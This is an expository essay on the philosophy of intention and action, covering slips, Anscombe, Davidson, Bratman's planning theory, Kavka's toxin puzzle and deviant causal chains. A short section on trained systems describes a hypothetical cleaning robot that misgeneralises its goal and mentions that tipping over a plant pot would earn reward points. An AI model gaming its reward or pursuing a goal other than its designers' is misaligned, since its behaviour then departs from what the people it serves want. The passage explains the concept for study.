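# Intentions, slips, and whether an action that departs from what was intended is the agent's own

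## What do "intention", "action" and "doing something intentionally" mean?

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something. It differs from a wish, which a person can have without being settled on anything, and from a prediction, which a person can make about their own conduct much as an onlooker would. The philosophy of action studies intentions and what people do because of them. Usually the two match, as when someone intends to make tea and makes it, but sometimes they do not, even though the person has not changed their mind.

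A slip is an action that departs from an intention the agent still holds, where neither a change of mind nor a false belief explains the departure. In an example from the philosopher Amaya's *Out of Habit*, a driver who has just moved house leaves work to go home and finds that she has driven to her old address. She knows that she has moved, and has only just returned the rental truck. Amaya also gives the example of writing last year's date on a cheque in early January.

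The case raises three questions. Did she do it, or did it merely happen to her? If she did it, did she do it intentionally? And is she answerable for it, for example to a friend who waited an hour outside the new house? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An action is attributable to a person when it is her own doing, and it can be attributable to her even if nobody ought to blame her for it. Amaya observes that people tend to hold one another responsible for slips, and he adds that calling something a slip does not excuse it.

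### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three headings, which most later writers have kept. A person can intend to do something in the future, can act with an intention (a further purpose for what they are doing now), and can do something intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates all three with its own author, who intends to complete the entry by the end of the month, is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, and is typing the words intentionally.

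The driver example contains all three. At four o'clock she intends to drive home after work but has not yet done anything towards it. At five she intentionally turns the key, with the intention of getting home. At the junction she takes the road to the old street. She still intends to go home, and on Amaya's account she is still acting with an intention. Whether she took that road intentionally is a separate and harder question.

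Intentions for the future are easy to confuse with predictions, because the same words can express either. Someone who says "I am going to be home late" may be predicting it or announcing a decision. Anscombe separated the two by the kind of justification the speaker could give. Someone who points to the traffic is making a prediction, while someone who says that she wants to finish a piece of work first is expressing an intention. Anscombe also considered cases in which a person can say both "I am not going to", expressing an intention, and "I am going to", expressing a belief. The driver might be in this position during her first week in the new house. She intends not to drive to the old one but, knowing her habits, expects that one evening she will.

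Doing what one intended is also different from doing it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. He does what he intended, but he does not skip breakfast intentionally.

Philosophers disagree about which of the three uses is basic. Anscombe began with intentional action. Donald Davidson, the other main source of the modern debate, began with acting for a further purpose and expected the rest to follow easily. In the introduction to his collected papers, *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he reports that he was wrong. Intending turned out to be the hardest of the three, and he came to think that the others depended on it. Most philosophers since have treated intention as a state of mind and used it to explain the other two. Examples include Michael Bratman's planning theory, on which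 intentions commit a person to later action and organise their further thinking, and the definition of intention as being settled on doing something.

A minority of philosophers hold that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it. Mistakes are a problem for this view. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He still has the intention, but it is odd to say he is on the way to doing something his wrong turn has made impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one of the more serious difficulties for the view, but not as a refutation.

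### One action, several descriptions

In an example of Davidson's, a man comes home in the evening and flips a switch. By flipping it he turns on the light, and by turning on the light he illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a burglar that somebody is home. Davidson insists that the man need have done only one thing, which is described here in four ways.

The man's reason fits some descriptions of his action and not others. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. If flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are the same event, this might seem to imply that he alerted the burglar because he wanted to turn on the light, which is absurd. Davidson avoids this implication by tying reasons to descriptions. On his account, a reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under a given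 description, has that property. The man favours actions that turn on the light, and he believes that this one, described as flipping the switch, will do so. He has no belief about the action described as alerting a burglar.

Anscombe reached a similar result by proposing that an action is intentional when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. An agent can refuse the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". If asked why he is flipping the switch, the man can answer "to turn on the light", but if asked why he is alerting the burglar, he can only say that he did not know he was. Both questions are about the same event, but he acts intentionally only under the first description.

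Repeating the question "Why?" also puts the descriptions in order. The man flips the switch to turn on the light, and he turns on the light to see the room. Each answer gives the intention with which he did what the previous description mentions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) points out that this order is the reverse of the one in which a person reasons from an end to the means. The man reasons from wanting to see the room to flipping the switch.

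Events therefore cannot be divided into intentional and unintentional ones, because the man's one movement at the switch would be both. The question "was it intentional?" is incomplete unless it specifies a description of the action. The same applies to the driver. Her journey was a case of driving, of using a familiar road, of going to the old house and of failing to go home. She may have done it intentionally under only some of these descriptions.

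Hornsby, another philosopher of action, prefers to say that the person did several things, including flipping the switch and turning on the light, and that considering the different descriptions is just a way of considering these things. On either wording, alerting the burglar was something the man did, but not intentionally.

### What counts as an action

In ordinary speech, "action" covers many things, including what an acid does to a metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action notes that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire does not. It also notes that a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle sets apart the things human beings do intentionally, such as going to the store or making a phone call. Philosophers of action mostly use the word for these intentional actions and whatever else a person does in the course of them.

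Grammar is a poor guide to whether a sentence reports an action. "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only the first reports something the speaker did as an agent. Davidson looked for a better test by comparing three ways a man might spill his coffee. In the first, he spills it on purpose. In the second, he means to empty his cup and does so, but he thinks it holds tea. In the third, somebody jiggles his hand. "He spilled the coffee" is true in all three cases, but the spilling is his action only in the first two, and he spills the coffee intentionally only in the first.

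According to Davidson, the difference is that the man who thought his coffee was tea intentionally spilled the contents of his cup, and that event was also the spilling of the coffee. Davidson therefore held that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. The action is then theirs under every other description too, so alarming the burglar was also an action of the man who flipped the switch.

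By this criterion, the driver can be the agent of the drive to the old house without having driven there intentionally, provided that what she did was intentional under some other description. But her drive is harder to explain than the coffee spill. The spill makes sense once we know that the man had a false belief about what was in his cup, whereas the driver had no false belief about where she lived.

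### Direction of fit

Beliefs and intentions can both fail to match the facts, but the two failures call for different corrections. Anscombe illustrated this with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both do their work well, they finish with identical lists.

Suppose the list says sugar but the basket holds salt. If the list is the detective's, he has made a mistake in his record and corrects it by crossing out "sugar". If it is the shopper's, crossing out the word would not help, because he has to take back the salt. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the detective repairs a mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper does so by altering the contents of the basket.

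Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". When a belief, like the detective's list, does not match the world, the belief is at fault. An intention is like the shopper's list, so if what a person does fails to match it, the fault lies in what they did. The idea is now standard, though Frost (2012), in a doctoral dissertation that builds on Anscombe's treatment of error, rejects it as a way of understanding her point.

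The shopper can also go wrong when he writes the list. He may add sugar because he thinks he has none, when there are two bags at the back of the cupboard. He then buys the sugar as he intended, but his belief was false, so he has made a mistake in judgement. If he instead comes home with salt because his hand went to the usual shelf, he has made a mistake in performance. Amaya, in *Agency and Mistakes*, credits Anscombe with this contrast but complains that she said little about mistakes in performance and dismissed them as a "rare exception", whereas he thinks they are common.

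Amaya also separates two kinds of standard that the word "fault" can blur. The first determines whether a piece of behaviour is an exercise of agency, and the second whether it is a successful one, which requires at least that the action satisfy the intention behind it. A mistake of the relevant kind meets the first kind of standard but fails the second. So neither the salt in the shopper's basket nor the driver's arrival at the wrong house shows by itself that the person did not act.

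### Terms for trained systems

Engineers build systems that steer vehicles, play games and answer letters, and these systems sometimes do things their builders did not want. Describing such systems requires a few more terms, which can be used without assuming that the systems have intentions.

Instead of writing out the desired behaviour rule by rule, engineers train an agent by starting with a program that has a great many adjustable numbers, letting it act, and giving the results a score, called the reward. An automatic procedure then changes the numbers slightly so that the kind of behaviour that scored well becomes more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of attempts. The result is a policy, the rule by which the trained agent maps what it observes to actions. In a chess program, the observation is the board position and the action is a move. Many policies assign a probability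 to each possible action *a* given an observation *o*, written π(*a* | *o*), so the agent's choice is partly a matter of chance.

Reward and policy are easily confused. The reward shapes the policy during training, but the finished system usually runs without any reward and need not represent or seek it.

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment, usually a word or part of a word. To write, it assigns a probability to each possible fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers commonly train the model further with rewards, such as scores based on which of two answers people preferred. In this training, the text so far is the observation and the next fragment is the action. When developers connect the model to other software, some of what it writes can serve as commands, such as to send an email or delete a file.

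People often say that a system has departed from its "trained goal", which can mean the designer's goal, the training signal or the acquired goal. For an imaginary cleaning robot, the designer's goal is clean floors. A computer cannot score "clean floors" directly, so the designers train the robot in simulated flats with a training signal of one point for every gram of dirt that enters its bin. In all the simulated flats the floors happen to be pale and the dirt dark, and the robot learns a policy of seeking out dark patches and brushing them. Clearing dark patches is its acquired goal, in the modest sense that its behaviour tends reliably towards that result, even when it has to get round furniture.

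Nobody could tell the three apart in the simulated flats, but they differ in a real home. Tipping over a plant pot and collecting the soil would earn points under the training signal but dismay the designers. The designers want flour removed from a white kitchen floor, and the signal would have rewarded removing it, but the robot drives past it. The robot also brushes a clean black rug for an hour, which neither cleans the floor nor would have earned any points. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the designer's.

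A divergent action is one that departs from a stated standard, so whether the hour on the rug counts as one depends on which standard is stated. It departs from the designer's goal and from what the training signal rewarded, but not from the acquired goal. The driver's case differs because her journey departed from an intention of her own.

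## How does an intention commit an agent?

An intention seems to commit a person in a way that a desire does not. People often act against one desire because they have a stronger one, and they need not be making a mistake. But we would naturally say that the driver who intended to go home and ended up at her old house made a mistake, which would be hard to explain if intending to go home were only wanting to. The most influential account of this commitment is the planning theory in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

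### Settling matters in advance

Bratman starts with intentions for the future and asks why people have them when they could wait and decide at the time. His first reason is that deliberation takes time and attention, which are often short at the moment of action, so it helps to deliberate earlier. His second is that people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities, which is easier if they know roughly what they are going to do.

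Bratman's example, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), is a weekend away that ends with a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Suppose that on Thursday the traveller decides to take this flight. His spouse can then plan to meet him when he lands, and he can arrange to see an old friend on Sunday afternoon. His plan is still partial, because he has not decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. He can leave these gaps for now, but not indefinitely. Bratman calls this requirement means–end coherence. A person must fill in a plan with means and preliminary steps, at least as far as he believes is now necessary for carrying it out.

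The intention to fly thus gives the traveller a problem to solve, and his other plans limit the solutions. He could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he is seeing his friend then, so he rules that out. A cab or a bus would get him there after the meeting, and he weighs the speed and convenience of each against its cost. Bratman describes prior intentions as a filter on options. The traveller's desires and beliefs still settle the choice between cab and bus, but only because his plans have already narrowed his options to those two.

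The filter depends on a demand for consistency, which Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, divides into weak and strong. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they fit together into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if, in addition, the plan could succeed if all the person's beliefs were true. Taking the limousine and seeing the friend might be weakly consistent, since the friend could come along. They are not strongly consistent if the traveller believes that the friend cannot leave home. Bratman holds that rational planners need strong consistency, other things being equal, because a plan has to work in the world as they take it to be. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend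 both.

Suppose the traveller decides to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one, without needing to decide again. This is what Bratman means when he says that intentions control conduct. Even a person's strongest desire may not control conduct in this way, since he may have it and still regard the question of what to do as open.

### When to reconsider

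Plans would be of little use if people kept reopening them, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. If the traveller learns that there are no flights on Sunday, he has to think again, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes to be impossible. If he learns that the flight will be nearly empty, he has no need to. The interesting cases lie between these, as when he hears that a string quartet he admires is playing near the hotel on Sunday evening. He can still fly, but he now has an attractive alternative that he did not consider on Thursday.

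To reconsider, he would have to think about a new flight, another night at the hotel and what to tell his spouse. Let *b* be what he would gain by changing his plan and *c* the effort of reconsidering it. If *b* is greater than *c*, reconsidering is worthwhile. If *b* is positive but smaller than *c*, he would change his plan if he reconsidered it, but it is reasonable for him not to reconsider. A second man with the same desires and beliefs, but no plan for Sunday, might reasonably go to the concert. The difference between them is the first man's prior intention, and such cases are central to what Bratman means by commitment.

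People seldom work any of this out, and whether they reconsider mostly depends on habit. Bratman judges such habits by their long-term effects, including whether others can rely on the person who has them. But Bratman also thinks that if the traveller finds it obvious that reopening the question would be better, even allowing for the drawbacks, the traveller ought to do so unless he has some special reason to distrust his own judgement.

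### Why the demands bind

Bratman argues that forming an intention does not in itself give a person a reason to act on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If it did, an irrational decision could create a reason that tipped the balance in its own favour, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. Treating an intention as a reason also makes the commitment too weak. A reason is one consideration among many, whereas a person who intends an end and rejects what he believes to be the only means to it is incoherent, whatever other reasons he has.

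In 1987 Bratman defended the demands on the ground that people who keep their plans consistent and coherent get more of what they want over time. But a habit that is useful overall can be unhelpful on a given day, and it is unclear why its general benefit should bind a person on that day. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman accepts that the practical benefits need supplementing and argues that the demands also track conditions of a planner's self-governance. To the extent that a person's plans conflict, he has no settled standpoint from which he governs himself. Bratman also came to treat the demands as prohibiting combinations of attitudes. If the traveller intends to fly, believes that he must leave at six and does not intend to leave at six, he can restore coherence by intending to leave at six or by giving up the flight.

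Some critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think that no special norms require intentions to be consistent and coherent, and that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. Stone, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, holds nearly the opposite view, that the norms need no further foundation because consistency and coherence are part of what it is to have an intention. If a man said that he intended to become a lawyer, knew that this required law school and had no intention of going, Stone would ask whether he was joking. This view is persuasive when someone disregards the means altogether. But not every lapse shows that the intention is absent, since a person can intend to go home and still take the wrong road through inattention.

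### Intention as desire plus belief

The oldest rival to the planning theory treats an intention as a desire suitably connected to a belief. Sinhababu (2013) gives a detailed version in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. On this account, a person intends an outcome if he meets three conditions. He desires the outcome. He believes that a certain situation will arise in which some behaviour of his would make the outcome more likely. And he is disposed to begin that behaviour once he believes the situation has arisen, with the desire and belief causing him to do so without further practical reasoning.

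On this account, the force behind a behaviour is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the agent thinks the behaviour raises the probability of satisfying it. If the traveller's desire to get home has a strength of 10, and he thinks that going to the airport raises his chance of getting home tonight from 0.1 to 0.9, the force is 10 × 0.8 = 8. He will set out unless some opposing desire produces at least as much force.

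Sinhababu then argues that a desire–belief account can explain the features of intention that Bratman thought it could not. Desires combined with beliefs about means already control conduct. They also lead people to think about means, because desiring something draws attention to its causes and effects. He thinks that not constantly reconsidering an intention needs no special explanation, since people do not constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He adds that intentions are sometimes less stable than Bratman suggests. In one example, Susie intends to leave her boyfriend and knows exactly how he will plead, but changes her mind when he does. She has learned nothing new, but seeing and hearing him has strengthened a desire she already had.

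Sinhababu explains the filter by people's beliefs about their own future. A traveller who expects to be on a plane on Sunday evening does not plan to be at a concert then, just as he would not plan to do something that required him to be Pope. Bratman holds that a person with incompatible intentions violates a norm on intentions as such, while Sinhababu treats the inconsistency as one of belief.

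This explanation is weakest when someone intends to do something without expecting to do it. Bratman considers a forgetful man who intends to post some bills on his way to work but does not believe that he will. If expectation alone ruled out conflicting plans, he should feel free to plan something incompatible with posting them. Yet it would be odd of him to do so while he still intended to post them. Sinhababu's aim is also narrower than Bratman's. He tries to explain how human minds realise intentions and expressly not what makes action rational, so even if he is right about the psychology, the question about norms remains.

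### Intention as judgement

Davidson had once hoped to explain intention through desires and beliefs, but in "Intending" (1978) he treated it as a kind of judgement. A person considering a choice makes many judgements of limited scope, for instance that the cab is better in so far as it is faster. On Davidson's later view, to intend to take the cab is to make an unqualified, or "all-out", judgement that taking it is desirable.

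Bratman's main objection to Davidson's theory concerns ties between options. Suppose the cab and the bus are equally good and the traveller knows it. He can pick one and intend to take it. If the all-out judgement ranks the cab above every alternative, he cannot make that judgement, so the theory implies that he cannot intend to take the cab. Davidson could weaken the judgement to say that the cab is at least as good as anything else. But then the traveller can make the same judgement about the bus, and the theory allows him to intend both, although he knows that he can take only one. The cab is his choice because he has settled on it, and neither form of the judgement captures this. Weakness of will, in which people judge one thing best and intend another, is a further problem for the theory.

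Davidson and Bratman also disagree about whether a person should keep an intention after learning something new. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what the person now knows, and he saw no general reason to keep the intention if that view turns out to be wrong. The traveller's view is corrected in this way when he hears about the concert, but according to Bratman he may still be right to keep his plan.

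### Intention as belief

"I am going to fly home on Sunday" seems to express a belief, and several philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. In David Velleman's early version, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. On this account, people want to understand what they are doing, so once they expect to do something, they are moved to do it. Kieran Setiya makes a weaker claim about intentional action, that someone who does a thing intentionally believes that he is doing it, or is more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or does it by doing other things of which this is true. This allows for a patient recovering from paralysis, who may clench his fist intentionally while unsure whether it is moving.

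This approach explains why it sounds strange to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". It also explains the demand for consistency, since inconsistent intentions would involve inconsistent beliefs. The first of Bratman's three replies is that some people, like the man with the bills, seem to intend something without believing that they will do it. The driver may be another example, if she foresaw her trip to the old house.

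His second reply is to Velleman. If people are generally moved to fulfil their expectations about themselves, someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should be moved to do that too. The third reply concerns means. Suppose the traveller believes that he will fly and that he will do so only if he leaves at six. For his beliefs to be consistent, he needs only to believe that he will leave at six. Bratman asks why he should also have to *intend* to leave.

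Sinhababu objects even to Setiya's guarded version, using a deliberately fantastic case. A wizard tells a girl that he has enchanted her so that whenever she intends to bounce in her chair, she will sit still and only seem to bounce. He is lying, but she is 99 per cent sure that it is true. When she starts to bounce intentionally, to save herself from a demon, she becomes less confident that she is bouncing than she would have been without the intention. Setiya had anticipated cases like this and proposed comparing the agent's confidence with what it would be if her automatic movements were shut down. Sinhababu finds this comparison artificial.

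A more everyday difficulty is that the driver, on finding herself at the old house, has to correct her journey. If her intention were simply a belief that she would go home, she could put things right by correcting the belief instead, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list. Defenders of the belief theory can answer that an intention is a special kind of belief, one that guides the action it is about. This guiding role then explains why the fault lies in the journey, so the theory has to include that role from the start.

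### Can a person intend at will?

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case to test whether people can form any intention they like just by deciding to. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to be paid, and any money you have earned will be in your account before the afternoon.

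You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day if that were the condition for receiving a million dollars. But you know that when the afternoon comes you will have nothing to gain by drinking it. If you plan to form the intention tonight and abandon it tomorrow, you do not really intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks, such as having yourself hypnotised or hiring someone to kill you if you do not drink.

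Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, and the billionaire has given you a reason only for having the intention. If an intention were an inner command, you could issue it at midnight. Kavka thinks intentions depend on reasons for action much as beliefs depend on evidence, and a person cannot believe something merely because believing it would be beneficial.

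Edward McClennen disagrees about how a rational person would fare. He considers a version in which the scanner also tests whether you are capable of carrying out the plan. A "resolute" person, who sticks to a plan when being the kind of person who would stick to it benefits them, would intend to drink, then drink, and end up a million dollars richer. Nothing unexpected has happened by the afternoon, so McClennen sees no reason to reconsider. He argues that Bratman should agree, since Bratman justifies habits of not reconsidering by their benefits.

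Bratman replies by appealing to his restriction. In the afternoon it is obvious to you that drinking would do you no good, so the general usefulness of a habit is no reason to go through with it. He and McClennen disagree about whether the benefits of having a policy justify each act the policy requires. If they do, as McClennen's view requires, commitment can bind a person to an act that all his present reasons oppose. Bratman accepts a weaker form of commitment because he thinks a person who reflects on his reasons could not endorse the stronger one. He conjectures, however, that someone designing an artificial planner might reasonably build in the stronger form, since the designer cares only how well the machine does in the long run.

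### A formal version

The planning theory appealed to computer scientists, who also needed agents that could act sensibly without endless calculation. Bratman worked on the problem with two of them, and their *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketched a design for a planner with limited resources. The best-known formal theory came from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They wanted to specify how artificial agents should balance beliefs, goals and intentions, and to approximate a theory of human action.

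Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if

1. *x* believes that *p* is not true now;
2. *x* has chosen that *p* be true later, which means that *p* comes true in every future compatible with *x*'s choices;
3. *x* will not give up this goal before coming to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

The first two clauses describe a goal the agent has yet to achieve, and the third adds the commitment. The third clause is too strict, since it would keep the traveller set on flying home even after his spouse rang to say she was coming to join him. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a version that depends on a background condition *q*, here that his spouse is at home. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* thus allows an agent to drop a goal that has been achieved, is impossible or no longer matters.

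An intention to do an action *a* is then a persistent goal with a particular content:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) = P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, [BEL(*x*, HAPPENS(*x*, *a*))]?; *a*))

P-GOAL stands for having a persistent goal and BEL for believing. The question mark indicates a condition that must be true at that point, and the semicolon means "and then". In words, *x* has a persistent goal of having done *a* just after believing that *x* was about to do *a*.

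Suppose the traveller intends to turn off the heating in his hotel room before he leaves. "P-GOAL" distinguishes this from a passing wish. "DONE(*x*, …)" makes it a goal that he do it himself, so the goal is not met if a cleaner turns the heating off. The belief condition rules out two other cases. In the first, his suitcase knocks the switch as he passes, and he had no belief beforehand that he was about to turn the heating off. In the second, he presses the switch thinking that it works the lights, so he believes he is about to do something, but not that he is about to turn off the heating. In both cases the room ends up as he wanted, but he has not done what he was committed to, which was to believe that he was about to turn off the heating and then do it.

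The condition is stricter than ordinary usage in one way. The man who meant to skip breakfast and then forgot about it did what he intended, in the ordinary sense, but he would not satisfy this definition. The condition is lenient in another way, because the belief must come before the action but need not help produce it.

Critics have objected mainly to the definition's reductive form. Cohen and Levesque build intention out of belief and choice, while Bratman had argued that it is a distinct state. The difference matters for side effects. A patient who chooses to have a tooth filled, and is sure that it will hurt, has chosen only futures that contain pain, so in the technical sense pain is one of his goals. Cohen and Levesque answer that he is not committed to it, because if he learned of a good anaesthetic he would drop the goal without having achieved it or thinking it impossible. But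 this answer requires that he be able to change his belief. A patient who could never stop believing that fillings hurt would keep pain as a goal for as long as he kept the filling as one, and he would still not intend to be in pain. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) contains the main alternative, which gives intention equal status with belief and desire and does not reduce it to them. In such a logic, a patient can intend the filling and expect the pain without intending the pain.

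### Changing one's mind and failing to act

Suppose the traveller is still in the hotel bar on Sunday evening when his flight takes off. He may have decided at lunchtime to stay for the concert. In that case he has revised his intention, and by staying in the bar he is doing what he now intends. People can still criticise him, since he may have let his spouse down or may change his plans too easily. But the first criticism is about what he owed someone else, and the second is about how he made up his mind.

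Alternatively, he may still intend to fly but have failed to leave. In that case, he has broken a standard that comes from him and still applies. A person's conduct can depart only from the intentions he has at the time. If he gave up an intention at noon, his conduct at six cannot depart from it.

Plans have levels, so a person can revise one part and keep the rest. If the traveller takes the bus instead of a cab because traffic is heavy, he has changed his mind about the means but still intends to fly, so he breaks no standard. Bratman regards such adjustments as characteristic of intention, since someone aiming at a target will adjust how he aims when he learns that it has moved. But if the traveller has not changed his plan and finds himself on the bus because he takes one every day at home, he has departed from his intention to take a cab, even if the bus reaches the airport in time.

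Some failures are not slips, because they involve no mistake in what the person did. He may fail because the road to the airport is closed. Or he may have misread the ticket and believe that the flight leaves at nine. His error is then one of judgement, since he carries out a sensible plan based on a false belief.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone has revised an intention or failed to carry it out, because the behaviour may be the same. The person's reaction when she notices what she has done is better evidence. The driver who realises that she is outside her old house says that she meant to go home, and turns the car round. She does not have to decide again where to go, because she never stopped intending to go home. If she had decided at the junction to take a last look at the old house, she could have driven the same route, but she would have had no mistake to correct.

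## When is something done intentionally?

The driver did not intend to go to her old house. It follows that she did not go there intentionally only if people must intend whatever they do intentionally, a claim Bratman calls the Simple View.

### The case for the Simple View

Bratman rejects the Simple View but admits that common sense leans towards it. Someone who is starting her car intentionally surely intends to do something, and since starting the car is what she is doing intentionally, it is natural to think that she intends to start it. She need not have planned this beforehand, because the view requires only that starting the car be among the things she intends as she acts. The view also correctly implies that the man at the light switch does not alert the burglar intentionally, since he does not intend to.

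Some philosophers have used the belief theory of intention against the Simple View. In an example of Davidson's, a man types hard, hoping to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that he will succeed. If he does succeed, he has made ten copies intentionally. But if intending requires believing one will succeed, he did not intend to make them. A defender of the Simple View can reply that the man did intend to make the copies, because he made them intentionally, and that intending therefore does not require belief. Bratman looked for an argument against the Simple View that did not depend on the belief requirement.

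### The two video games

Bratman's argument starts with a player guiding a missile towards a target in a video game. The game is hard and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled and hits the target in the way she was trying to. She hits it intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. This is not a problem for the view, since a person can intend to do something without being confident of succeeding.

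Suppose she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View implies that she intended to hit it. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so she must have intended to hit that one too. This isn't a problem for the Simple View either, because she might have hit both.

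Finally, suppose that the games are linked, so that both machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. The player knows that she can hit either target but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either. Playing both games may still be her best strategy. If each missile independently has a 30 per cent chance of being on course, playing one game gives her a 30 per cent chance of the reward. Playing both gives her the reward whenever exactly one missile is on course, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. She plays both and hits target 1. Bratman's argument is then as follows:

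1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. Her attitudes to the two targets are alike, so she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she cannot hit both, so it would be irrational of her to have both intentions.
5. But she is not being irrational.
6. So the Simple View is false.

The fourth step relies on the planning theory's demand for strong consistency. One could object that the demand has exceptions, because incompatible intentions are worth having when they improve the chance of a reward. Bratman replies that the player does not need them. To improve her chances she has to *try* to hit each target, which she can do without intending outright to hit each one.

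Another objection is that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", which she can consistently intend. Bratman accepts this description of someone with a single gun who can aim only at the area around both targets. But his player aims at each target separately. She adjusts her left hand by watching one target and her right hand by watching the other, and she stops trying to hit target 1 because she sees that she has hit target 1.

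On Bratman's own account, a person who acts intentionally intends something, but not necessarily the thing she does intentionally. The player might intend to try to hit target 1 and to try to hit target 2, which is perfectly consistent. Bratman uses the term "motivational potential" for what a person could do intentionally in carrying out a given intention, given her desires and beliefs. Hitting target 1 is within the motivational potential of the player's intention, although it is not what she intends. Bratman admits that the term is a placeholder and explains nothing by itself. A full theory would replace it with specific conditions, and he suggests one rough set. A person does A intentionally if

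1. she wants to do A and for that reason intends to try to do A;
2. she does A in the course of carrying out that intention;
3. she does A in the way she was trying to do it;
4. her meeting the second and third conditions depends, in an appropriate way, on her relevant skills.

Defenders of the Simple View reply that the player's intention to try is hard to tell apart from an intention to hit target 1. It gives her a settled objective and guides her hand, and she drops it once she has hit target 1. If it plays the same role as an intention to hit target 1, refusing to call it one looks arbitrary. It would also be strange if a person could rationally pursue a goal wholeheartedly but could not rationally intend it. Amaya's *Two Kinds of Intentions* (2018) is one of the more recent defenses of the view.

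Bratman can answer that the intention to try does not do all of this. The traveller who intended to meet his friend ruled out the afternoon limousine, but the player who is trying to hit target 1 does not rule out hitting target 2. The disagreement is therefore about whether an intention must rule out options incompatible with it. If it must, the video game example refutes the Simple View. Otherwise, a defender can keep the view by allowing exceptions to the demand for consistency, but must then explain why that demand applies to plans for next Sunday and not to the player's aims.

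Bratman is not certain that every intentional action involves an intention of some kind. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball, you might blink and catch it. You don't blink intentionally, but you seem to catch the ball intentionally, even though you may not have intended anything.

### When an intention causes the right result in the wrong way

A person can also intend a result, and bring it about because she intends it, without doing so intentionally. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, discusses three well-known examples.

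- **The climber.** In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could achieve this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.
- **The nephew.** In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man wants to kill his uncle. This so agitates him that he drives recklessly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.
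- **The gunman.** In Daniel Bennett's example, an unpractised gunman shoots at a man and misses. The shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death.

In each case someone dies or is left to fall because another person wanted it, but the person who wanted it did not bring it about intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of causal link between an intention and its fulfilment a deviant causal chain. Such chains are a problem for any theory that counts an action as intentional just because the agent's reasons caused it. Requiring an intention as well as a desire does not solve the problem, because the climber might decide to let go on the count of three and be so shaken by his decision that his hand opens at two.

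The nephew intentionally drove and the gunman intentionally fired, and things went wrong afterwards. In the climber's case, things went wrong earlier, between his state of mind and the movement of his hand, so he did nothing intentionally. Keil follows the philosopher John Bishop in calling the climber's case basic deviance and the other two non-basic.

Jerome Shaffer proposed a repair that appeals to the agent's plan. He suggested that if an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if she also brings about the means intentionally. The nephew did not intentionally run over his uncle as a means of killing him, so he did not kill him intentionally. But this does not help with the climber, because loosening his grip required no further means, and if he had a plan at all, events matched it.

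Keil points out that hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it, so a mismatch cannot by itself make a causal chain deviant. If a gunman aims at a man's heart but the bullet hits a lung and kills him, most people would still say that the gunman killed him intentionally. The plan does not determine how far events can depart from it before the killing is no longer intentional.

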